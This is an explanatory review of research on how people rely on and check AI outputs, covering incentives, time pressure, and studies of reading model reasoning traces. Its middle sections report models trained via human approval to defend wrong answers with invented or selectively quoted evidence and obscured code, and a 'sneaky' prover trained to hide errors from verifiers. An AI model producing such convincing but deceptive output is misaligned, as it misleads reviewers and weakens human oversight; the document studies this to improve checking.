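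The best reply is that an explanation can expose a bad answer without making the right one easier to verify. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. In terms of the rule, the explanation has raised the doctor's estimate of *p*, which helps the doctor decide where to spend time. Fok and Weld accept that this can happen but consider it rare. A believable explanation can reassure the reader about a wrong answer, and a bad explanation may lead the reader to reject a correct one. Even a reader who is right to be suspicious still has to solve the problem from scratch.

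*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* presents another challenge. It found that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, in which people looked for shortest paths in networks or corrected spelling and grammar. Leaving out part of an explanation presumably doesn't make the answer easier to verify, so the benefit probably came from making people think. Vasconcelos and colleagues can fit such results into their account by saying that such interventions make blind reliance require more effort. They also note that in an earlier experiment, forcing people to think reduced their reliance on correct answers as well as wrong ones.

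Fok and Weld's claim is therefore too strong if "only" means that nothing else can reduce overreliance. It is more defensible as advice about where to look for the largest gains. It also applies only to decisions about single outputs. Fok and Weld agree that explanations can also help developers find faults in a model or help auditors assess it.

Some reasoning traces are easier to check than others. A reader can check an algebraic derivation line by line, but a trace about whether a borrower seems reliable may offer nothing to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly contrasts sources, which make verification easier, with explanations, which may only make an answer feel complete. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few ways to produce explanations that are much easier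 to verify than the task is to do, and suggested building some.

### Changing what people are paid for

If reviewers respond to incentives, an organization could change the incentives instead of the explanations. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right, *h* the person's chance, *r* the reward for a right answer, *k* the penalty for a wrong one and *e* the cost of the effort. Accepting is worth *ar* − (1 − *a*)*k*, and solving is worth *hr* − (1 − *h*)*k* − *e*. The person does better by accepting when

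*a* ≥ *h* − *e* ÷ (*r* + *k*).

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and the effort of solving the problem feels like losing 1 penny. A person who would be right 70% of the time should then accept the answer of any AI that is right more than about 53% of the time. Relying on an AI less accurate than oneself is therefore rational, even for someone who knows both success rates. Higher stakes would shrink the gap between 53% and 70%. A bonus for solving the problem correctly alone would remove it, if the bonus equalled the penny value of the effort divided by the person's success rate.

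Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people in the United States. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, then either accepted the suggestion or moved to another screen to choose a category themselves. People usually beat the AI on ten of the images, the AI usually beat people on another ten, and the two did about equally well on the rest.

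Sixty people worked under each of three pay schemes, which all paid at most £1.80. The baseline scheme paid 6 pence for every right answer. The fixed bonus scheme paid 3 pence for a right answer and another 3 if the participant had chosen to solve the image. The targeted scheme also paid 3 pence for a right answer, but its bonus was 6 pence and applied only to the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

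| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI suggestions accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted where people usually beat the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted where the AI usually beats people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Right answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
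| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer suggestions, as the cost-benefit account predicts. The overall acceptance rates probably exaggerate the drop, because the analysis gives extra weight to participants who always or never accepted. Averaging the three groups of images equally gives acceptance rates of 48% for the baseline, 21% for the fixed bonus and 33% for the targeted bonus, which is still a large drop.

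The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report the overall gain of one percentage point as highly significant, with a *t* statistic of 5.04. But the effect is 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people in each group, an effect of that size would ordinarily give a *t* of about 0.5, too small to distinguish from chance. The gain of about seven points on images where people usually beat the AI is more promising, but by the same calculation it could also be due to chance.

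The fixed bonus also rewarded people for appearing to think. Some participants said they chose to solve an image even when they agreed with the AI, just to collect the extra money. Answers that matched the AI's could also come from independent attempts that reached the same correct answer, but matches were far more common under the fixed bonus than under the baseline. The drawbacks of the targeted bonus were that participants reported a higher mental load and completed fewer images.

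The experiment involved no explanations or reasoning traces, and participants solved problems instead of checking someone else's reasoning, so it supports only the account's claims about incentives. Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be serious in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make effort burdensome and pay may not reflect the value of independent judgement. They think their bonuses would be harder to introduce where workers have fixed salaries or results take a long time to appear.

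## How well people follow and check model reasoning

Paying reviewers to check helps only if they can find the errors when they try. In several experiments, researchers gave people model-written reasoning and some time to judge it, then compared their judgements with known answers.

### Working out which steps mattered

Levy and colleagues asked whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a trace influenced a later one. They first had to find this out for the models themselves. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 each solved 15 grade-school math problems, which gave 30 traces. To test whether sentence *i* influenced sentence *j*, the researchers deleted sentence *i*, kept all the other text before sentence *j*, and had the model write sentence *j* again. Sentence *i* counted as an influence if

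*M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ⱼ₋₁ without *s*ᵢ) ≠ *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ⱼ₋₁),

where *q* is the problem, *s*₁ … *s*ⱼ₋₁ are the sentences before *j*, *M* is the next sentence the model writes, and ≠ means that the two sentences differ in meaning.

The models always chose the most probable next token, so only the deletion could change the sentence. Another AI model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers treated scores of 2 or less as a change and scores of 8 or more as no change, and discarded the pairs in between. They never deleted the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would have written it again.

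Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence. The top-scoring half earned a bonus.

Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and spending longer did not make them more likely to be right. A science degree or experience with reasoning traces made no difference either. Participants did better on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on those from Qwen-3 (20.9%, below chance).

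Pooling the participants' answers helped only a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct on ten of them (40%). The abstract gives 42%, which is not a possible score out of 25. Random guessing would get at least ten right about one time in 14.

One question shows why the test was so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One marked sentence restates the problem, including the length of the sprints, and another is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The correct answer is the remark about breaking things down, although the restatement looks like the obvious choice. Without the restatement, the model could presumably still find the 60 meters in the problem, whereas the remark affected what it wrote next.

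The test therefore measures how well people understand the model's behavior, and a low score does not mean they would miss errors. Someone checking the argument would be right to connect the 60 meters with the restatement, because the fact appears there. Both models also solved all 15 problems correctly, so there were no wrong answers to catch. If a fact appears twice, the deletion method can fail to show that the model relies on it, because the model can use the other copy. The result is discouraging mainly for developers who hope to learn from a trace why a model behaves as it does. Other researchers have tested error detection directly, with plain and interactive traces.

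### Checking claims with an explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help people decide if a claim is true. The 200 claims, half of them true, came from a dataset whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other people. A search program retrieved ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) used them to write a short explanation of why the claim was true or false.

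The researchers divided 80 people into five groups, and each person judged 20 claims with no time limit. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw the ten paragraphs were right 73% of the time and took 2.53 minutes per claim. Those who saw the explanation instead were right 74% of the time and took 1.01 minutes. The paragraphs contained about 1,880 words, which would take almost eight minutes to read at the average speed, so even the slower group must have skimmed them.

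The explanation looks like a clear improvement until the results are split by whether ChatGPT was right about the claim.

| What people saw | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was right | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two explanations, one for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

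When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed a reason to look closer. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so people would have scored slightly higher by accepting every explanation.

Showing the paragraphs next to the explanation raised the time to 2.7 minutes per claim, but people still accepted most of the wrong explanations. Showing explanations for both sides reduced overreliance but made people less accurate when ChatGPT's single explanation would have been right, because they had to choose between two plausible arguments. Weighting the two columns by how often ChatGPT was right gives this group an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with the paragraphs alone.

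People who rejected a wrong explanation most often said that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice of the United States, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It then wrote that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and lies in a cemetery in the Bronx. A reader can see that contradiction without outside knowledge. Another explanation, which misled some participants, ranked Joe Torre third in career wins among baseball managers, although he was fifth. As with the missing leap day in the invoice trace, readers can catch that error only if they know the fact or look it up.

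Si and colleagues' participants had no special knowledge of the claims. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 tutors, who had relevant training, and 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of talent. They completed five rounds of 20 items, with no AI, with only a verdict from GPT-4, or with the verdict and some form of explanation. In every round with AI, the verdict was right on 16 of the 20 items.

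| | Tutors, verdict only | Tutors, verdict and written reasoning | Others, verdict only | Others, verdict and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts accepted (overreliance) | 66.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Right verdicts rejected (underreliance) | 20.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Correct judgements overall | 70.3% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Seconds per item | 5.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 11.9 |

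Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, but had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Both groups were less accurate than GPT-4's verdicts alone, which were 80% accurate. Highlighting the relevant words in the praise also took people longer and had no clear effect on overreliance or underreliance.

Even the small rise in average accuracy depends on how often the AI was right. If *p* is the share of right verdicts, the written reasoning changed the tutors' accuracy by about

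5.0*p* − 9.0(1 − *p*) percentage points,

because they rejected fewer right verdicts by 5.0 points and accepted more wrong ones by 9.0. At *p* = 0.8 this is a gain of 2.2 points. It falls to zero at about 64%, and with an AI that is right half the time it becomes a loss of 2 points. This assumes that the tutors would react to the reasoning in the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, and each tutor saw only four wrong verdicts per round, so the break-even point is rough. But it explains how reasoning can raise a team's score without making anyone better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

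### Training a model on human approval

If people accept explanations that sound coherent, training a model on their approval could teach it to sound coherent even when it is wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training chatbots. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to write outputs that the second scores highly.

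Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how well people could judge a model before and after such training. They used two tasks:

- **Questions about a long passage.** The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read.
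- **Programming problems.** The model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program on them.

For the passages, the researchers tried using both people's judgements of arguments on the same task and general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, as sources of approval. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

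The false-acceptance rates below cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of approval | Time allowed | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements on the same task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

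Human approval of all outputs, right or wrong, rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. After the model was trained on judgements from the same task, people's verdicts on the passages were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing between two answers. People weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

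Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One defended answer A at first and answer B by the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence that people found convincing. Training therefore removed much of the self-contradiction that had exposed wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment.

The programs changed similarly. They became more tangled, so the students relied more on tests, and the wrong programs often passed all three to five tests a student wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and was also wrong, but its layout made the error easy to find.

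When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward was the cause, since the training method was otherwise the same. The models had only about seven billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what reviewers would accept today.

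### Training a model to be checkable

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model this way on grade-school math. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training much of its text was unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimized ones.

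To keep solutions readable, the researchers adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Ideally, the verifier accepts the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong one, including those that a similar model writes to deceive it (soundness). Training alternates between the two models:

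1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The researchers add the new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to its training data and start another round. Both models restart from their original state, so only the verifier's data changes.

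Let *V* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The prover's reward is

- *V*, if *V* is positive and the solution suits the role (correct when helpful, incorrect when sneaky);
- −*V*, if *V* is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role;
- −1, if *V* is zero or negative.

The helpful prover therefore receives a penalty when its correct solution convinces the verifier less than average. This pushes it to show its work in a form the small verifier model can follow.

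For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and excluded four whose judgements were no better than chance. The rest made almost 16,000 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, again with 45 seconds per solution. As the rounds progressed, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did as well on these solutions as on the original model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

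The evidence that people can resist the sneaky prover is much weaker. The contractors' accuracy on its solutions fell over the rounds, but this was a pilot study in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. If the decline is real, the game also produces a model that is better at hiding errors from people, which is useful for training checkers but dangerous if misused.

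The readable solutions were less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The helpful prover improved only half as much as it did when trained on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the earlier results as 60% accuracy for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. The method also needs problems with known answers, and it worked only when the verifier was a suitable size. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training compute worked well. One with a ten-thousandth led to repetitive nonsense, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard for people to judge.

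Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite its solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system with small models. The solver answered 57.0% of math problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translator's rewritten solutions were correct. A single model trained with a version of the original game scored 22.3%. During training, Kim and Lee penalized the translator when it made a wrong answer look convincing. They found its output shorter and better structured, but did not test it on people.

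The translator is called "faithful" because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but this does not show that it was faithful to the process that produced the answer.

### How readable recent traces are

Developers have since trained reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model in much the same way, and its solutions became unreadable. But most recent traces are at least intelligible, judging by the near-perfect legibility scores Emmons and colleagues reported.

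Results are less favorable when people rate the traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models on several kinds of reasoning text and also asked people to rate the text. DeepSeek-R1's traces produced the most accurate models, but people rated them the least comprehensible and predictable, and the most mentally demanding and frustrating to read. People found correct traces generated by an algorithm easiest to understand, but those traces improved the models least. Summaries of R1's traces were also easier to read than the originals.

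These ratings describe how hard the reading felt, and a text that is easy to read can still contain an error. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* includes a more direct test of checking, although small AI models did the checking instead of people. The models looked for errors in math traces, and the researchers scored them from 0 to 1 using F1, which is high only when most warnings are right and most wrong traces receive one. Some errors were planted, and others occurred naturally on problems that most of the 12 reasoning models had failed.

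| Model that wrote the traces | F1 on planted errors | F1 on natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.47 |

The natural errors of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, were much harder for the small models to catch. GPT-OSS-20B, a less accurate model from the same family, scored 0.63 on natural errors. Some of this gap may come from the test, since a more accurate model gets more of the hard problems right and F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer. Still, experiments with planted errors could overstate how well a checker catches a strong model's natural errors.

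The same researchers tested whether common reward models, which score outputs during training, give higher scores to traces that help a weaker model reach the answer. They found almost no relationship, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.02 for individual traces. Training with these reward models would therefore do little to make a model write traces that a weaker model can use.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that, across 13 evaluations, models became easier to monitor as their chains of thought grew longer. But longer traces also take people more time to read, so a more informative trace can still be too long for a reviewer to finish.

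## What time limits do to review

A time limit could harm a review in two ways. The reviewer might accept more of the AI's outputs, which would increase overreliance but reduce underreliance. Or the reviewer might become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and so make more mistakes of both kinds. Accepting more outputs does little harm when the AI is nearly always right, but a reviewer who can't tell right from wrong outputs adds little however accurate the AI is.

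Experiments that give everyone the same time limit cannot separate these effects or show that the limit had any effect. To do either, researchers have to give comparable people different amounts of time for the same task.

### Sick aliens against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) adapted the alien puzzles of Lage and colleagues. Participants saw an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, then prescribed one medicine. Two medicines were valid, but one accounted for more of the symptoms and scored 1. The other scored 0.5, and anything else scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation, and participants could easily check that symptom against the rules.

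Each participant worked under one of four arrangements:

- **No AI.** Participants solved every puzzle alone.
- **Advice before.** The recommendation and explanation appeared together with the puzzle.
- **Advice after.** Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.
- **Mixed.** Each puzzle used one of the other three arrangements at random.

Time pressure came from two timers on the screen. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red at zero and kept counting into negative numbers, but participants could take as long as they liked.

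In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timers showing in every other block. In the second, 316 people did a single 20-minute block, either with or without timers. Overreliance in the table is the share of flawed recommendations, including second-best ones, that participants adopted. Each cell gives the result without timers, then with them.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
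|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| No AI | 58% → 59% | 63 → 41 | – |
| Advice before | 74% → 72% | 48 → 39 | 51% → 56% |
| Advice after | 75% → 75% | 65 → 56 | 37% → 42% |
| Mixed | 70% → 65% | 61 → 44 | 59% → 65% |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice before | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
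| Mixed | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

The results were clearer in the second experiment, where timers raised overreliance by a statistically significant 18 percentage points when participants saw the advice first. When they gave their own answer before seeing the advice, the increase was smaller and less certain.

Accuracy fell by only three points in both cases, partly because half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point. Also, only 40% of the recommendations were flawed, so an 18-point rise in overreliance affects about 7 puzzles in 100. People without AI lost 15 points, so the advice helped people more when they were in a hurry, even though they checked it less well.

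Working faster also exposes a reviewer to more of the AI's mistakes. At the average speeds, a person who saw the advice first would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and adopt about 2.6 flawed recommendations. With timers, that person would finish about 29 puzzles and adopt about 6.9. A person who worked with timers but saw the advice after deciding would finish about 22 puzzles and adopt about 3.8.

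In the first experiment, overreliance among people who saw the advice first rose from 51% to 56%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The rise was probably small because people still felt time pressure after the timers were removed. People who started without timers worked slowly in that block, but after a timed block they kept working fast when the timers were removed again. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn to do the task quickly and keep doing so, even if it makes them less accurate.

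Practice could also have made people faster. But people in the second experiment who never saw a timer also had 20 minutes of practice, and they averaged 76 seconds per puzzle when they saw the advice first, compared with 48 in the untimed blocks of the first experiment. The shorter blocks may explain part of that gap. If the habit of hurrying is real, an organization that lifts a quota for its most important cases may still get hurried reviews, though the experiment was too short to show how long the habit lasts.

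People who adopted many of the AI's flawed recommendations in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed arrangement with timers, these people scored about 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The others scored about the same in either order and were faster when the advice came first.

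### Thirty seconds per question

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that a time limit lowered accuracy but barely changed how often people followed bad advice. The study used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

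Some participants could consult a chatbot next to each question. The chatbot was GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short rationale. The first study had 359 participants and no time limit. Participants without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access scored 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when they were wrong. These scores include questions on which they never opened the chatbot. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access also raised people's confidence in their answers by about 12 points, although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

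The second study gave 228 people 30 seconds per question and let another 257 take as long as they wanted. The unaided scores below come from one randomly placed question that everyone answered without the chatbot. Frequent users are people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct, people who used AI once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |
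| Correct, frequent users, right advice | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Correct, frequent users, faulty advice | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Followed right advice after opening the chatbot | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed faulty advice after opening the chatbot | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Among frequent users, the time limit lowered scores by about eight or nine points whether the chatbot's advice was right or wrong, so the gap between the two conditions stayed at about 59 points. If time pressure had simply made people more willing to accept the chatbot's answers, the gap should have grown.

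However, Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so the score mixes wrong answers with missing ones. If 30% of people ran out of time on the unaided question and the rest did as well as people with no limit, accuracy would fall from 46.9% to about 33%, almost exactly the observed result, without anyone reasoning less well. Some people probably did reason less well under the limit.

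Timeouts could also hide a rise in overreliance, even though the rate of following faulty advice stayed flat. Someone who opened the chatbot and ran out of time before typing presumably didn't count as following its advice. If timeouts explain the whole fall in following right advice, from 80.3% to 67.4%, then about 16% of those attempts timed out. If the same share timed out with faulty advice, the people who answered in time would have followed it about 86% of the time, up from 74.6%. This is only a possibility, because timeouts may not have been equally common in both cases.

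The questions also left little room for a time limit to increase reliance on faulty advice, because three-quarters of the people who consulted the chatbot followed such advice even without a limit. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, so a hurried person might have given the same answer alone. In the alien puzzles, wrong recommendations had no such intuitive appeal, and people with plenty of time rejected most of them.

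The third study had 450 participants and no time limit. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% for the others, but still followed more than half of it. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). The decision rule for checking would predict this when errors cost more, but the group received the money and feedback together, so the study can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether the same measures would work with a 30-second limit.

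### Which answer comes first

Anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to AI advice. It adopts the explanation that moving away from the first answer takes effort, and people stop once they reach a plausible one. If so, a person with less time would stop sooner.

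They also describe anchoring mathematically. For a yes-or-no question, let *R* be the odds of "yes" before seeing any evidence, *D* the factor by which the evidence should change those odds, and *A* the factor by which the AI's answer should change them. The person's final odds are

*R*^γ × *D*^α × *A*^β.

A reviewer who weighs everything correctly has all three exponents equal to 1, while one who anchors on the AI has β greater than 1. Suppose an AI flags an invoice as fraudulent. The odds of fraud start at even (*R* = 1), the invoice itself points 3 to 1 against fraud (*D* = 1/3), and a flag from this AI should double the odds (*A* = 2). The correct final odds are 2/3, a 40% chance of fraud, so the reviewer should clear the invoice. With β = 2, the odds become 4/3, a 57% chance, and the reviewer treats the invoice as fraudulent.

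In an online experiment, Rastogi and colleagues varied how long people had to decide after seeing an AI's prediction, and found that more time reduced anchoring. They then gave people more time when the AI was less confident, but overall performance was about the same as under other ways of dividing the time. When people also saw the AI's confidence, though, the method helped them move away from the AI's wrong, low-confidence predictions. A drawback is that wrong predictions made with high confidence get the least time.

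Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, apparently found the opposite. Their participants made an initial decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, and were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had more time for the final decision. The effect of less time for the initial decision depended on the task.

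The two results may differ because people saw the AI's answer at different points. Rastogi and colleagues showed it first, so time helped people move away from it. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, people already had their own answer and generally stuck to it, so they needed time to move towards the AI's. On this reading, time pressure makes people more likely to keep the answer they already have. That would also explain why overreliance in the alien puzzles rose most when the advice came first.

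Asking for the reviewer's own answer first has drawbacks, though. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a clinical imaging study, participants looked for findings on X-rays and saw the AI's results either immediately or after recording a first diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues cite this study for the concern that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to good advice. In the second alien experiment, people with timers also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, about a third more, when the advice came after their own decision. Forming an independent view of a long problem could take a reviewer much longer, perhaps as long as doing the task without AI.

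A person's first answer also protects them only if they have some reason to believe it. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants judged each review alone, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was wrong on half the reviews. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw highlighted words, and a third saw reasons written by ChatGPT. In the timed part, participants earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds.

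The time limit did the most harm to people who saw written reasons. They became less likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it, and less likely to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right. Haduong and Smith conclude that stress led people to rely more on the AI. But greater reliance alone should have led people to make more corrections when the AI was right, so the pattern looks more like a loss of judgement. The evidence for the drop in corrections is weaker, because a statistical model of all the groups together found a clear effect only on keeping right answers. Extra reliance was still part of the problem for some participants, one of whom wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

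ChatGPT wrote its reasons to justify whichever label it was given, and could have defended either. People in a hurry were reading a fluent argument that contained almost no evidence, which may be why the written reasons did worst under the time limit.

Participants used only about 20 of their 30 seconds on average, and Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to unnecessary rushing. In the alien puzzles, people who had timers and saw the advice first also took only 41 of the recommended 60 seconds. The hotel reviews, however, were 45 to 120 words long and would take 11 to 30 seconds to read once at average speed. For the longest reviews, the limit left no time to read the AI's reasons as well.

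### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Professionals might cope better with time pressure because they have more knowledge to check the AI's answer against. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

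Pathologists routinely make such estimates because some genetic tests are reliable only if a sample contains enough tumor cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one common test. In 38 of 560 estimates (7%), a participant who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without. In another 29 cases, the AI's estimate led a participant to change a wrong answer to a right one.

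The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for images on which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong, so the pathologists accepted a higher share of the misleading advice. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, and some people would have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt anyway.

When the AI misled people, they ended up further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 percentage points on average) than without it (19.4). The researchers take this as a sign that time pressure makes such errors more severe. But each group had only 19 cases and the results varied widely, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

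The evidence that pressure increased reliance is stronger. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each participant moved towards the AI's estimate. If *I* is the participant's unaided estimate, *A* the AI's and *F* the final one, the measure is

|*F* − *I*| ÷ (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its estimate. A pathologist who first says 30%, sees 50% and settles on 40% scores 0.5. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

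*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis of the same experiment, estimated how much weight people gave to their own unaided estimates and to the AI's. When the AI's estimate was ten points higher, the final estimate was 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. Part of this increase may come from the unaided estimates, which people also made under the countdown. If the countdown made those estimates less consistent, they would predict the final estimate less well, and the statistical model would assign more weight to the AI's estimate even if people didn't trust the AI more. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

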